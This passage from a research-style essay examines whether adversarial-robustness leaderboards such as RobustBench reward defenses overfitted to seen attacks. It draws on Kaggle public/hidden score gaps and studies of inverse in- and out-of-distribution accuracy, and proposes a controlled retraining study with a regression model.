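Competitions on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, allow a similar check. Kaggle publishes a ranking during the contest based on one part of the test data, then computes the final ranking from a hidden part. According to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), Roelofs and colleagues found in 2019 that the public ranking was a remarkably good guide to the order on the hidden data. Exceptions occur, and *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) plots the contests with the widest gaps between the two scores. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a team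 that led the public ranking in a particle-physics contest but finished eighth. The team said it had "played" the public leaderboard by adjusting its settings semi-automatically, and its public score had a sharp peak that did not appear in its score on the hidden data.

Adversarial leaderboards are more exposed to tuning in one respect, because RobustBench's test images and attacks are all public and developers can run the whole test as often as they like. Hidden test data also becomes less reliable with repeated use. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the ARC Prize, a reasoning contest whose organizers saw a risk of overfitting after reporting about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks.

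Some evidence suggests that defenses haven't overfitted to the test images. As one of their tests with changed images, Li and colleagues ran the seen attack on the new CIFAR-10 images that Recht and colleagues had collected. In most of these tests, accuracy on the original images predicted accuracy on the changed ones with an R-squared above 0.9, and Li and colleagues don't name the new CIFAR-10 set among the exceptions.

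Overfitting to an attack type is harder to rule out. The slope between seen and unseen accuracy is about 0.47 for CIFAR-10 L-infinity models and 0.56 for ImageNet ones. A new attack type is deliberately a different task, so the distribution gap could produce these low slopes without any selection. Recht and colleagues' reasoning, by which a slope below one might suggest selection, depends on the new test being almost the same task as the old one. The equivalent of Kaggle's hidden data would be a hidden attack rather than a hidden set of images, because a defense that fits L-infinity attacks would also do well on new images under those attacks.

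### Datasets where the two scores move in opposite directions

The order isn't always as stable as in those experiments. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for cases where accuracy on familiar data rises as accuracy on shifted data falls. Their main example is Camelyon17, a set of medical images for detecting tumours, with test images from a different hospital. They took ten networks that differed only in their random starting point and retrained the last layer of each with ten random seeds for one to ten epochs, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For a given network, classifiers that trained longer tended to do better on the familiar hospitals and worse on the new one. A second method, which pushes classifiers to rely on different features, made the pattern much clearer. They also found inverse correlations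 to some extent on four of five further datasets.

They explain this with features that predict the label in the training data but mislead elsewhere. For example, one class might usually appear against a certain background in training, while another class appears against that background in the shifted test set. A model that learns to use the background is then more accurate on data like the training set and less accurate on the shifted test set. They prove for a simple linear model that adding such a feature lowers the error on data like the training set and raises it on shifted data if the shift is large enough.

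The inverse correlation disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers with ten epochs of standard training and plotted all ten networks together. These classifiers had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data but widely different accuracy on data from the new hospital. Studies that keep only the models with the best score on familiar data can therefore miss a trade-off.

Adversarial leaderboards select models in a similar way, since developers usually submit the checkpoint and settings that did best on the seen attack. Dai and colleagues also kept the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on the test set in their experiments on model size and extra data. The positive correlations across published defenses may therefore hide a trade-off that would appear if developers also released the versions they rejected. The training-budget experiment includes such versions, and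 mUAR rises and then falls in that experiment. In some of Teney and colleagues' Camelyon17 plots, accuracy on the new hospital also rises with accuracy on the familiar ones up to a point, then declines.

Teney and colleagues suggest that the size of the shift determines the pattern. Under small shifts the two scores rise together, larger shifts can break or reverse that relationship, and extreme ones leave every model with low accuracy. Attacks on CIFAR-10 L-infinity models roughly follow this order, from a slightly larger L-infinity budget, where the ranking barely changes, to LPA, where almost every model fails. The comparison is only approximate because there is no common scale for the size of a shift between attacks. Teney and colleagues also say that it's difficult to estimate how often inverse correlations occur.

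### A study that could separate selection from specialization

If leaderboards select for overfitted methods, newer defenses should do worse on unseen attacks than older ones with the same accuracy on seen attacks. Li and colleagues list results for 20 CIFAR-10 models, which allow a rough check. The table groups these models by the year of their paper and gives the median of each column separately.

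| Year of paper | Models | Seen attack | Unseen attacks | Points from the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | 8 | 53.7% | 31.2% | about −1 |
| 2021–2022 | 6 | 65.4% | 33.6% | about −2 |
| 2023 | 6 | 67.5% | 35.6% | about −1 |

Accuracy on unseen attacks rose along with accuracy on seen attacks, and the distance from the trend does not steadily decline. Among three methods compared by stability constant, the newest also has the smallest gap between seen and unseen attacks. For L-infinity models, the constant is 2,310 for plain adversarial training (2017), 2,164 for TRADES (2019) and 2,057 for the method by Rebuffi and colleagues (2021). For the L2 versions, it falls from 1,110 to 940 and then 458.

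This is only weak evidence against selection. The newer models are often larger, and many were trained on extra images, which could hide a decline caused by the methods themselves. The 20 models are also a small fraction of the 396 on the list. All the unseen attacks in these tests date from 2020 or earlier, so people developing the later methods could have tried them.

A better study would remove these differences. Neither OODRobustBench nor MultiRobustBench was built for this purpose, but their methods could be adapted as follows:

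1. Group training methods by publication date, and retrain each one from scratch with the same architecture, images, number of epochs and perturbation budgets.
2. Repeat the training with smaller and larger budgets, and save checkpoints throughout, including ones that do badly on the seen attack.
3. Test every checkpoint on attacks that appeared after the newest method, using a strong search for each attack.
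4. Add a new L-infinity attack as a control, to find defenses that developers have tuned to AutoAttack in particular.

Four attacks from the 2023 ImageNet suite (Wood, Glitch, Kaleidoscope and Pixel) would suit tests of methods published up to 2022. Attacks from 2025 or later would postdate every defense in RobustBench's main table, where the latest entries are from 2024.

The results could then go into a regression:

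unseen accuracy = a + b × seen accuracy + c × publication year + d × training budget

A negative c would mean that newer methods do worse on new attacks than older methods with the same accuracy on seen attacks and the same budget, as selection by leaderboard predicts. A negative d would mean that training any method harder against one attack reduces its robustness to others, which is specialization. If both were close to zero, a low slope b would explain the shrinking gains without overfitting. The model may need a nonlinear term for the budget, because mUAR in the experiment by Kang and colleagues rose and then fell as the budget grew.

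Such a study would need a fair number of methods. Suppose the methods scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each of two date groups has ten of them. The difference between the group averages has a standard error of 0.9 points, so the study could detect only a decline of about 1.8 points or more. One defense like HE, 16 points above the trend, would raise its group's average by 1.6 points and could hide most of that decline. Comparing medians would avoid this problem, as would retesting any such defense with attacks adapted to it.
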